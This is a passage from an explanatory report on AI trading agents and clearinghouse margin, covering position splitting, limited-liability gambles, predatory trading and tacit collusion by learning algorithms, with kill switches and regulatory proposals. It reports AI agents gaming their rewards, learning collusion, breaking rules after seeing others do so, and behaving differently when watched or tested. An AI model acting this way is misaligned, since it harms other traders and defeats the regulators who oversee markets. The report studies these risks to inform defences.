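The trading experiments also conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Hansen and Lee measured whether agents ignored their own private signals to follow the crowd. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same misleading comments. Agents that never copy anyone can still buy the same futures if they read the same news and reason about it in the same way.

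The reason positions are alike makes no difference to the default waterfall. Five members could still fail together if their agents shared a blind spot, even if agents herd less than humans and so probably cause fewer bubbles. The danger is greatest after a long calm in the market, because similar agents may keep prices accurate and give firms the confidence to take larger positions. One piece of false information could then mislead all the agents.

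Asking firms which model they use would reveal only part of the risk, since Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies can behave alike. Menkveld's extra margin for crowded trades is more promising because it depends on the positions, not on who or what created them. It would still come too late if the agents all changed their positions within a few minutes.

In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will simulate a financial market and compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models. The researchers want to see how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. On 4 June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

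Because it focuses on how managers divide their portfolios, it would help to show whether agents crowd into the same investments, but not necessarily what happens when they have to find cash by a deadline.

None of the experiments described here tests whether many agents would fail together when a clearinghouse makes margin calls. Alpha Arena came closest, but it ran on Hyperliquid, which makes no margin calls. A firm that receives one from a clearinghouse has time to respond. If all the agents sell to raise cash, they could start a margin spiral. If they keep their positions because they were instructed to, their owners may default together.

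A useful experiment would simulate several clearing members whose agents have leveraged positions, limited cash and a payment deadline. The clearinghouse would raise margin as prices became more volatile and close out the positions of any member that failed to pay. Researchers could then count how many members defaulted in the same close-out period, first when all the agents ran on one model and then when they ran on several.

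## How a profit-seeking agent could work around margin rules

An AI trading agent can follow every margin rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. It can split a position among several clearinghouses so that each holds too little collateral, or take bets whose worst losses fall on other people. It can also profit from other traders' forced sales, or collude with rival agents without contacting them. People have traded ahead of forced sales for decades, and learning algorithms have colluded in simulations. The evidence for the first two strategies is mainly theory and arithmetic.

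An agent doesn't have to be built to cheat to work around margin rules. It will pursue whatever its reward measures, as Hall warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. If the reward is profit per dollar of collateral, the agent can raise its score by trading better or by using less collateral.

### Splitting a position between clearinghouses

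A large position costs more per contract to close than a small one, because each sale lowers the price of the next. Margin should therefore rise faster than the position. Concentration charges, which Einar Aas never paid, are meant to make it do so. *Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties* (Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, 2015) shows that such charges also reward traders for splitting their positions across clearinghouses.

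Suppose that every 1,000 futures contracts sold at once lower the price by $10 a contract. A clearinghouse that has to sell 100,000 contracts pushes the price down by $1,000 and loses $100 million. This formula collects exactly enough to cover it:

margin in $ millions = 0.01 × (thousands of contracts)²

Now suppose the trader divides the position equally among clearinghouses that all use the formula.

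| Clearinghouses | Margin at each | Total margin | Cost of selling everything | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| 2 | $25m | $50m | $100m | $50m |
| 4 | $6.25m | $25m | $100m | $75m |

The cost of selling does not change, because if the trader defaults, all the clearinghouses sell into the same market at the same time. With two clearinghouses, each has collected enough margin to cover a $500 fall in the price but faces a $1,000 fall.

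The simple margin formula used earlier creates no such incentive, since half the position needs half the margin. The fix for Nasdaq Clearing's 2018 problem introduces it. Glasserman and colleagues add that a clearinghouse could test its margin model against past prices and find nothing wrong, because the price history may not contain a joint sale of this kind. The US and European rules they reviewed did not require clearinghouses to allow for a member's default elsewhere.

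This is a theory, and the paper documents no dealer that split its trades to save margin. But it does show that the conditions for doing so existed. ICE Clear Credit, then the largest clearinghouse for credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults), charged margin that rose steeply on large positions, and nearly all the major dealers belonged to several clearinghouses. The private contracts behind the 2022 nickel crisis showed how dangerous unseen positions can be, though that does not mean the traders were trying to avoid margin.

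Splitting trades between clearinghouses can require more margin, because dealers cannot offset trades at one against trades at another, as Benos, Huang and colleagues explain in *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation* (2019). A dealer that buys 1,000 contracts at one and sells 1,000 at the other has no overall risk but must post margin at both. This gives a market maker a good reason to use a single clearinghouse, but not an agent with one large bet in one direction, which has no trades to offset.

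The same firms could also bear the shortfalls twice, because clearinghouses share many of their members. *Systemic risk in markets with multiple central counterparties*, by Veraart and Aldasoro, models how stress passes between clearinghouses through these shared members.

### Charging for the whole position

The crudest fix is for each clearinghouse to assume that the trader has an identical position at every other one. With two clearinghouses, each would double its charge, from 0.01 to 0.02 times the square of the position. A trader with 50,000 contracts at each would post $50 million at each, or $100 million in total, which covers the full cost. But a trader that kept all 100,000 contracts at one clearinghouse would post $200 million, twice what is needed.

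The repair also fails if the clearinghouses disagree about how far a large sale moves the price. Suppose one estimates that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by $20 and the other estimates $10. A trader that wants to minimise its margin sends only a third of its position to the more cautious clearinghouse. In the model, each clearinghouse then adjusts its margin to cover its own estimate of the cost of closing the whole position. The cautious one has to charge more for its smaller share, so its share falls further, to 20%, then 11%, then 6%.

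The more optimistic clearinghouse's estimate determines margin for the whole market, which Glasserman and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If the more cautious clearinghouse was right, traders post only half the margin needed.

Sharing data would be a better fix. Glasserman and colleagues suggest that a clearinghouse could charge high margin by default and offer a reduction to members that disclose their positions elsewhere. The clearinghouses could then calculate one margin charge on the total position and divide it between them. A trader would pay $100 million for 100,000 contracts wherever it held them, so an agent would gain nothing by splitting its position. However, positions are commercially sensitive, so firms have reason to keep them private.

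The paper also recommends that clearinghouses plan for each other's sales when they rehearse a default. The joint exercise by 38 clearinghouses in November 2025 was a step toward this.

### Bets whose worst losses fall on someone else

Suppose a trade earns $1 million with 90% probability and loses $20 million with 10% probability. On average it loses money:

0.9 × $1m − 0.1 × $20m = −$1.1m

Now suppose the agent's owner is a company with $5 million, all of it posted as collateral. If the trade fails, the company goes bankrupt and its shareholders owe nothing more. For them the trade is worth:

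0.9 × $1m − 0.1 × $5m = +$0.4m

Limited liability makes a bad trade worth taking for the agent, because someone else has to cover the other $15 million. The $1.5 million difference is that party's average loss.

More collateral weakens this incentive. At $9 million, the owner's expected loss equals its expected gain, and above that the trade is not worth making. Margin can therefore deter a bad bet even when it is far too small to cover the loss, which is a strong argument for setting it high.

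Trades with rarer losses are harder to deter. Suppose a different trade earns $1 million with 99.5% probability and loses $300 million otherwise, so that it loses about $0.5 million on average. Margin set to cover 99% of outcomes does not reflect the $300 million loss. If the owner can lose only $5 million, the trade is worth about $0.97 million to the owner on average, and removing the incentive would take $199 million of collateral. Clearinghouses run stress tests partly to catch such risks, but they can test only the scenarios they think of.

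The incentive to gamble is also strongest when the collateral is nearly gone. If an account holds $1 million and the owner can lose no more than that, a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $10 million gains the owner $4.5 million on average. A trader that had to pay its losses in full would gain nothing on average. Continuous liquidation of the kind crypto exchanges use can close the account before the agent makes that bet.

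The clearing member's liability for its clients is the main defence. If a client made the failed $20 million trade, the member owes the missing $15 million, so it loses an average of $1.5 million each time the client makes the trade. If the member charges the client $1.5 million for that risk, the client's average gain of $0.4 million becomes a loss of $1.1 million, the trade's true average loss. The member can also demand more collateral or refuse the business.

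This works only if the member recognises the risk. An agent that makes the $20 million trade ten times has a 35% chance of winning all ten, and its record would look excellent. Some traders, like Aas and most users of crypto exchanges, also have no clearing member above them. Clearing members have limited liability too, so losses beyond a member's capital fall on the default fund.

### When the agent does not count the loss

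Collateral gives owners a reason to limit risk because they lose it when a trade fails. It gives an agent the same reason only if the agent's reward includes that loss. The table uses the $20 million trade again.

| What the reward counts | Value with $5m of collateral | Value with $10m of collateral |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | −$1.1m | −$1.1m |
| Only the owner's collateral | +$0.4m | −$0.1m |
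| Gains but no losses from a default | +$0.9m | +$0.9m |

Higher margin changes the agent's choice only in the second row. In the first row, the agent already refuses the trade, and in the third, it would take the trade at any margin its owner could post. A developer could create the third case by accident, for example by giving the agent a fresh account after every default in training without subtracting the lost money from its score.

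The owner still has good reason to fix such an agent, but may discover the mistake only after the first large loss. Hall would hold the managers responsible even if a complex model behaved differently from the simplified explanation they relied on.

All of this rests on argument, as no one has observed AI agents doing it. People have taken similar risks, though. Hall was a young trader in the 1990s, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was making large profits with borrowed money. A senior trader told him, only half joking, "The more you do, the more you make." LTCM almost collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

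### Trading ahead of a forced sale

LTCM's troubles gave other traders an opportunity to profit, because when a large trader has to sell, rivals that know about it can sell first and buy back at a lower price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) develop a theory of this strategy in *Predatory Trading*.

Suppose a trader must sell 10,000 shares to meet a margin call. The price is $100 and falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares sold. A rival that also owns 10,000 shares sells them at the same time and speed. Together they push the price down to $80, and each receives $90 a share on average. The rival then buys its shares back as the price recovers to $90, paying $85 on average.

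| | Trader sells alone | Rival sells too |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $90 | $80 |
| Forced seller receives | $950,000 | $900,000 |
| Rival's profit | $0 | $50,000 |

The rival's profit comes entirely from the forced seller. The rival needs less margin as it sells, because it already owns the shares and its position is shrinking, so the margin calls go to others. A bystander with enough collateral to survive a fall to $85 would have been safe if only the forced seller had sold, but now has to sell as well.

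The bystander's sales give the rival another chance to profit. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a trader can gain by triggering another trader's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders. In their model, predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the forced seller's position is large compared with what other traders can buy. It is most intense when there are few predators. Similar agents at several firms might behave much like a few predators, but nobody has shown this.

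The evidence from human traders is fairly good, though much of it is anecdotal. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite research that found that floor traders in Chicago exploited their knowledge of the hedge fund LTCM's positions in Treasury bond futures. *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms that had dealt with LTCM sold the assets it needed to sell. The official inquiry into the 1987 stock market crash found that some aggressive institutions had sold because they expected automated hedging programs to sell more.

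According to Hall, high-frequency programs already try to predict other traders' orders. Some first buy from a large institution, then detect that it has more to sell and start selling too. Hall shares the Bank's worry that a learning agent might make shocks worse because it profits from them. But he presents this as a thought experiment, and said in 2024 that he was not seeing it in the market.

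Margin rules can help a predatory trader by making forced sales predictable. A clearinghouse sets a deadline for each margin call, and a crypto exchange publishes the threshold at which it liquidates a position. If traders' positions are also public, as on some blockchain exchanges, rivals can estimate when the forced selling will start.

### Secrecy and realistic prices

One fix is to value large positions more carefully. In the example, the 10,000 shares are worth $1 million at the market price, $950,000 if the trader can sell them quietly, and $900,000 if a rival sells too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn that a trader who estimates selling costs from normal markets may underestimate them in a crisis. A clearinghouse that made the same mistake here would value the shares at $950,000 and hold $50,000 too little if a rival joined the selling.

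Another remedy is to keep the sale secret. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite predation as a reason to avoid very strict disclosure, and they note that market makers in London wanted to delay reports of large trades for this reason. The same concern helps explain why Nasdaq Clearing invited so few bidders to its auctions in 2018.

Sharing data on traders' positions would stop them from splitting those positions, but it seems to conflict with secrecy. The conflict is manageable if clearinghouses and regulators can see a trader's total position and its rivals cannot. Publishing everyone's positions would also stop the splitting, but it would reveal each trader's position to its rivals.

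### Collusion without an agreement

Margin covers possible losses, so it does not respond to harm that earns the trader a profit. Navinder Sarao's spoofing is an observed example.

Collusion can be even harder to notice. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Each trader buys | Price rises by | Profit |
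|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Two traders can both earn more if they trade less aggressively, but each is tempted to cheat. Human cartels usually need to communicate to prevent cheating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning algorithms could prevent it without communicating.

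They simulated a market in which two algorithms traded a new asset in every round. Both knew what the asset was worth. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who responded only to the price, and a market maker that set the price from the total orders. The algorithms did not know how the market worked or that they had a rival. Each kept a score for every possible trade in every situation and updated it after each round:

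new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The algorithms began by trading mostly at random and gradually shifted to the trades with the highest scores. In the main low-noise test, where random orders were small, they captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing.

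The algorithms did this by reacting to prices. Each held back unless the last price had moved sharply, which usually meant that someone had traded aggressively. Both then traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. In the example above, an algorithm that cheats gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in each of two rounds of competition, so cheating is unprofitable. The researchers confirmed the pattern by moving the price with an unexpected outside order, after which the algorithms punished each other.

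When random orders were large, the algorithms could no longer tell from prices who had cheated, but they still earned more than they would have by competing. An algorithm that traded aggressively and had bad luck gave that trade a very low score and rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the trade was usually profitable. After good luck, it repeated the trade until the score fell to a realistic level. Both algorithms ended up trading too cautiously, which raised their profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the first mechanism "artificial intelligence".

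The more the algorithms colluded, the harder it became for other traders to trade without moving the price, and the further prices were from the asset's true value. Colluders also take smaller positions than they would if they competed. In the example, each buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, so at a fixed margin rate each would post a quarter less collateral.

### How far the simulations carry over

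In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejected the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without any agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, especially for the second mechanism, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge earlier research might not have counted as collusion. But other traders get worse prices whatever the behavior is called, and the name matters mainly to the law. Dou and colleagues argue that competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so they may have no case against algorithms that learned to hold back on their own.

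A stronger objection is that the simulated market was unusually easy to learn. Its rules never changed, and the algorithms needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle into stable behaviour. No real market stays the same for that long. But firms do train trading algorithms in simulated markets, so an agent could learn to hold back before it trades in a real one. It is less certain that the agent would still hold back against a rival trained elsewhere.

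Language-model agents might need far less practice, since their training already covers a great deal about markets and cheating. The nearest evidence comes from programming rather than trading. In the experiments described in the previous section, most agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a teammate get away with it. In a June 2026 speech, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). If trading agents behave that way, their explanations will be poor evidence of why they traded.

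Officials have become more worried, though mainly about what agents could do. In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) added that regulators may struggle to detect collusion because agents' strategies can be opaque and change quickly.

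Higher margin would do little about any of this, because colluding agents can pay it out of their profits. It could even help them by driving out smaller rivals. In the simulations, the algorithms colluded less when more of them competed, so keeping the market open to many traders is a partial remedy. Market-abuse investigators have to deal with the rest, which means looking for harm even in the accounts of traders that have met every margin call.

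## Rules and proposals for AI trading agents: controls outside the margin system

Order limits can stop an AI trading agent before it builds a position that a clearinghouse would have to guarantee. Trading firms, clearing members and exchanges already use such limits for all kinds of automated trading. In 2026 regulators began asking whether AI agents need stronger controls, including a switch that could stop trading across a whole market.

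### How much trading agents do today

Large financial firms use AI agents widely but rarely let them trade. The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied to the survey and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents.

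| What the firms' agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms, or about nine in a sample this size, expected to use agents to execute trades within the next year. The 2% represents about two firms. It is not a count of AI trading agents, because an agent that acts within preset rules may also place orders without anyone approving each one.

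Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with the survey. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, traders who thought AI agents were far from replacing them cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their employers seem to agree for now.

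Small investors can already go further than most banks in letting AI agents trade. Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to a share-trading account on 27 May 2026 and soon added options, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Public, SoFi and Coinbase launched agent products between March and June. Robinhood uses dedicated accounts for agents, notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect an agent at any time. The dedicated account is probably the most useful of these protections. As long as the agent cannot borrow or sell options, it can lose only what the customer put in, even if nobody notices a problem.

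Robinhood's terms describe connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and they leave the risk of the agent's trades with the customer. Such terms can divide a loss between a broker and its customers, but they do not bind a clearinghouse. If agents ran up debts that customers could not pay, Robinhood, as a clearing member, would still owe the clearinghouse the money.

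On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these products and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that brokers could use the "third-party" label to avoid their normal duties to investors, and that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades.

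### Checks between an agent and the clearinghouse

An agent's order to buy futures can be subject to a limit at three points before the exchange matches it with a sell order. The clearinghouse receives the trade only after the match.

| Where the order is | Who sets the limit | What the limit can block | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the trading firm | The firm | Any order from its own agents | The firm may skip checks to save time |
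| Passing the clearing member's controls | The bank or broker that guarantees the client | Orders beyond the client's credit limit | The member sees only trades it clears |
| Arriving at the exchange | The exchange | Orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced | The exchange sees only its own market |

US futures rules require checks at the second and third points. Under rules the CFTC adopted in 2012, clearing members must set limits for each client based on factors such as position size, order size or margin. They must automatically screen client orders that execute automatically. At least once a week, they must stress-test any client positions that could seriously hurt them. The automatic screen matters more for AI agents, which could open and close many positions between weekly tests.

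In 2020, the CFTC adopted three principles on electronic trading for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. It must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls, and it must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The exchange decides what the controls are and where to set them.

The principles replaced a stricter plan, under which some automated trading firms would have had to register and keep their source code for inspection. Inspectors could learn a lot from the code of a fixed algorithm like Knight's router, but much less from the code around a language model, because that code does not show how the model will respond to future news.

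Speed has been the usual reason for weak checks, since each check delays an order. In 2012 the Chicago Fed researchers found that most interviewed firms that built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some clearing members relied entirely on the exchange's limits. One exchange said it could spot a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly.

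The argument about speed is much weaker for language-model agents. An agent that spends several seconds reasoning about a trade loses almost nothing if a check adds a few millionths of a second.

Each clearing member sees only the positions a firm holds through it, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose a trading firm uses three clearing members and buys $100 million of futures through each. At the two-day margin rate from the first worked example, it posts $4.94 million with each member. It has another $8 million in cash, and each member sets its limit by assuming that the full $8 million is available to cover a loss. If the futures fall 12%, the firm owes each member $7.06 million beyond its margin. The firm could pay any one of these debts, but together they come to $21.2 million, which leaves the members $13.2 million short.

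The members could prevent this by asking for the client's total positions, but a client may refuse and take its business elsewhere. A regulator could require the disclosure.

Credit limits are best at containing unpaid debts. They restrict the other two kinds of damage only by capping an agent's size, and a wealthy client's cap may be high.

### Testing and kill switches in Europe

European Union law already covers AI trading agents, although lawmakers wrote it with simpler programs in mind. It applies whenever a computer algorithm sets details of an order, such as its price, size or timing, with little or no human involvement. The main technical rules date from 2017, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

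A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again before any substantial update. Some of this testing must take place away from the live market. When the algorithm first trades live, the firm must limit it by measures such as order value, position size and number of exchanges. The firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. It must also monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts that reach staff within five seconds of a problem.

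If trading had stopped after five seconds, HanMag would have lost about 1.6 billion won at its average rate of loss, or 8% of its capital, instead of more than 200%. Knight, at its own average rate, would have lost about $850,000. But staff still have to respond to an alert, and Knight's spent much of their 45 minutes looking for the fault, so a limit that blocks orders automatically is safer.

Testing is the weaker part of the European rules when the trader is an AI agent. An agent's behaviour, unlike a fixed algorithm's, can change after it passes a test because a supplier updates its model or someone rewords its instructions, and a firm may not consider either a substantial update. Breeden also cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a good test result is less reassuring for an agent than for ordinary software.

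The rule limiting the first live trades deals with both problems fairly well. If a firm returned an agent to small positions after every change to its model or instructions, a bad change would cause smaller losses. The Options Clearing Corporation's intraday charge cannot limit losses this way because it is based on the agent's behavior in the previous month.

The rules also require firms to monitor their own algorithms' trading for signs of market manipulation. This is one of the few existing duties aimed directly at harm that profits the trader. But it depends on firms reporting strategies that make them money, and software that looks for known patterns such as spoofing may miss collusion that no one planned.

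### A kill switch for the whole market

An ordinary kill switch stops one firm's trading. In June 2026 Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She compared them to circuit breakers and kill switches, but presented the idea as a question for research and did not propose a design.

Her reason was that agents at different firms might react to the same trigger in the same way, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Jakubowski reported that Jonathan Hall gave a similar warning about trading agents the same month.

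A kill switch could stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Existing circuit breakers already stop all trading, but they respond to price moves rather than evidence of faulty AI. Stopping only the agents would be more selective, but it would create a serious problem by removing buyers as well as sellers.

Suppose traders are about to place orders to buy $100 million of futures and sell $120 million.

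| | Orders to buy | Orders to sell | Sellers' excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trades | $100m | $120m | $20m |
| AI agents' share | $70m | $60m | |
| After switching off the agents | $30m | $60m | $30m |

The switch raises the ratio of selling to buying from 1.2 to 2, so the price would probably fall faster. A switch aimed at agents would be safest if it also triggered a short trading pause for everyone, as the E-mini's stop logic did in 2010, and gave people time to replace the agents that had been buying.

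The exchange would also have to know which orders came from agents. European exchanges already keep records that identify the algorithm behind an order, but not the AI model the algorithm runs on, so the records would be little help if one company's model failed at many firms at once.

A failure of that kind is plausible. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. If a supplier had to withdraw a faulty model, it would in effect switch off every agent using it, whether or not the exchanges were ready.

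A halt also applies only in the markets that take part. The economist Tobias Adrian warned at the same conference as Breeden that fast automated trading may spread to less liquid assets, many of which trade privately. He expects circuit breakers and kill switches to work less well there because trading is more scattered. Many of the large positions behind the 2022 nickel crisis, for example, were private.

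Of the three kinds of damage, a market-wide switch is most useful against disrupted prices. It can also stop an agent from adding to its losses, though the agent's existing positions and debts remain. It would do very little about agents that profit from harm, because collusion can make prices slightly worse for months without the sudden move that sets off an alarm.

### When stopping the market makes things worse

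When real emergencies are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose AI agents cause one dangerous crash in five years, or about 1,260 trading days. Suppose also that an alarm that halts trading has a 95% chance of detecting the crash and a 0.5% chance of going off by mistake on any other day. Over the five years, it would produce an average of about 0.95 correct halts and 6.3 false ones, so about seven of every eight halts would be mistakes.

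Halting trading by mistake for five seconds does little harm, but closing a market by mistake for a day could leave firms unable to raise cash. More disruptive halts should therefore require stronger evidence. This favours short automatic pauses, with a person deciding whether to extend them.

A halt can also leave a firm with an unfinished hedge. Suppose an agent buys $100 million of shares and is selling $100 million of futures to offset the risk. It has sold $50 million when regulators switch off AI trading. If prices then fall 5%, the firm loses $5 million on the shares and gains only $2.5 million on the futures, a net loss of $2.5 million that the full hedge would have prevented.

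CME Group's credit controls reduce this problem by letting a customer that has exceeded its limit still place orders that lower its risk. A market-wide switch could do the same, but the exchange would often misjudge which orders lower risk. Selling more futures would make this firm safer, but an exchange that could see only the firm's futures would mistake the sales for a growing bet on lower prices. Letting a person at the firm take over the account would be simpler, provided the firm still employed people who understood the position.

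Margin calls make it more dangerous for a firm to be stuck in a position during a trading halt. If the firm must pay by 3:00 p.m. and the halt stops it from selling anything to raise the money, the halt can cause the default it was meant to prevent. Any plan for a long halt should therefore include the clearinghouses. They could delay collecting some payments, but they would then have to find other money to pay the firms whose positions gained value.

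The threat of a halt can also speed up a fall. If trading will stop when an index is down 7%, a trader who needs cash today has good reason to sell when it is down 6%. Those sales push the index towards 7%, which gives other traders a reason to sell before the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause, but the limits were so close together that sellers had a strong reason to rush after the first pause, before the second limit closed the market.

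AI agents might strengthen the magnet effect. Many people would not know where the limit was or would be slow to act, while an agent could calculate the best moment to sell. If several agents made the same calculation, they would all sell at once. A clearinghouse's payment deadline would add to the pressure to sell.

### Rewarding agents for doing less harm

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Unlike a halt, this might deter an agent from causing harm in the first place. It is also the only idea in her speech that clearly applies when causing harm is profitable.

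In the earlier example of predatory trading, an agent made $50,000 by selling alongside a trader who was forced to sell, and that trader lost an extra $50,000. An agent rewarded for profit alone would do this every time. If its reward also subtracted the losses it caused others, the trade would earn it a reward of zero, or less than zero if any bystander was harmed.

Deciding which losses to subtract from the agent's reward is difficult. Every dollar one trader gains on a futures contract is a dollar somebody else loses, so an agent whose reward subtracted all of other people's losses would gain nothing by trading futures. The reward would have to subtract only losses that the agent caused by distorting the price. But an agent that sells on real bad news also moves the price, and other investors benefit when prices reflect the truth sooner.

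Firms would also have little reason to adopt such a goal voluntarily, because a firm whose agent passed up the $50,000 might lose business to a rival whose agent took it. A regulator could make the goal compulsory, but it would then need to check what agents had learned. An agent may end up pursuing a different goal from the one its developer wrote down, as Breeden's own concern about drifting objectives suggests.

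Breeden's office had been working on the idea for some months. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank could explore it in its market simulations with foreign counterparts. Project Logos, one of these simulations, is a sensible place to start because a badly designed reward would do no damage there.

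### Whether to write new rules now

Most regulators are still gathering opinions. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board began consulting on sound practices for using AI in finance. The 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Practices like these could prevent a failure like Knight's, which careful testing and a clear emergency plan would probably have caught or shortened. They offer less protection when every firm is careful but many agents cause harm by doing the same thing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised this problem in November, noting that agents could strain markets even while working as intended. It found that important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

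In the United States, CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance that would also consider their risks, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He asked the industry for advice. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that at a CFTC forum on 28 October, he gave the example of a refrigerator that earns a return on its owner's cryptocurrency and asked who would be accountable for such a program's actions.

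The client and its clearing member are liable for a cleared trade, no matter who or what placed the order. It is less clear whether the client could then recover the money from the company that built the agent. Liability for manipulation is even harder to determine, because many of the laws depend on the trader's intent.

British regulators have gone a little further. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator also plans a framework covering agents' identity, their authority to act for someone, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Identity matters because a kill switch or a credit limit cannot work on an agent that nobody can trace to an owner.

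The case for waiting is that few agents trade yet and the technology changes quickly, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues against rushing to write rules, even though it expects risks to shift from single firms to the whole system. The Treasury Committee had accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. Breeden rejected that criticism in her April letter. She agreed that such tests were valuable and described work on AI scenarios, but warned that the risks could rise rapidly.

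Both sides can be right about different rules. It is too early to say which goals an agent should have or how to recognise a faulty agent. But automatic limits on orders, positions and losses work the same way whatever technology is used to trade, and the cases from HanMag to Citigroup show why firms need them. Regulators could make those limits compulsory now without predicting how AI will develop.

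### Collateral for each agent: the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from April 2026, would require escrow or collateral to back an agent's transactions in advance. In escrow, a neutral party holds a payment until the agent has done its job, and returns the money if the agent fails. Collateral could compensate the customer for a loss larger than the payment.

Suppose a customer pays an agent $100 to invest $10,000, and the agent buys the wrong shares and loses $2,000. Escrow would return the $100 fee, but the customer would recover the $2,000 only if someone had also posted at least that much collateral.

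Escrow keeps each agent's money separate, whereas clearing members share a default fund. The two arrangements differ greatly in cost. Suppose 20 firms run agents, and each agent could cause a loss $100 million greater than its ordinary margin.

| | Each firm posts its own $100m | Firms share a $200m fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | $2bn | $200m |
| Cost to each firm | $100m | $10m |
| One agent fails | Its owner pays | The fund pays |
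| Five agents fail together | Their owners pay | $300m still to cover |

The shared fund needs a tenth of the money because it is sized to cover no more than two firms failing at once. Separate collateral doesn't depend on how few firms fail at once, so it would work much better if many agents shared a blind spot. It also gives each owner a stronger reason to control its agent. But few firms would agree to set aside $100 million for an event that may never happen, and those that did would probably trade less, leaving fewer buyers in a crisis.

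A mix would make more sense for trading. Firms could keep sharing the cost of rare, unrelated failures, and post their own extra collateral for crowded trades, as Menkveld proposed.

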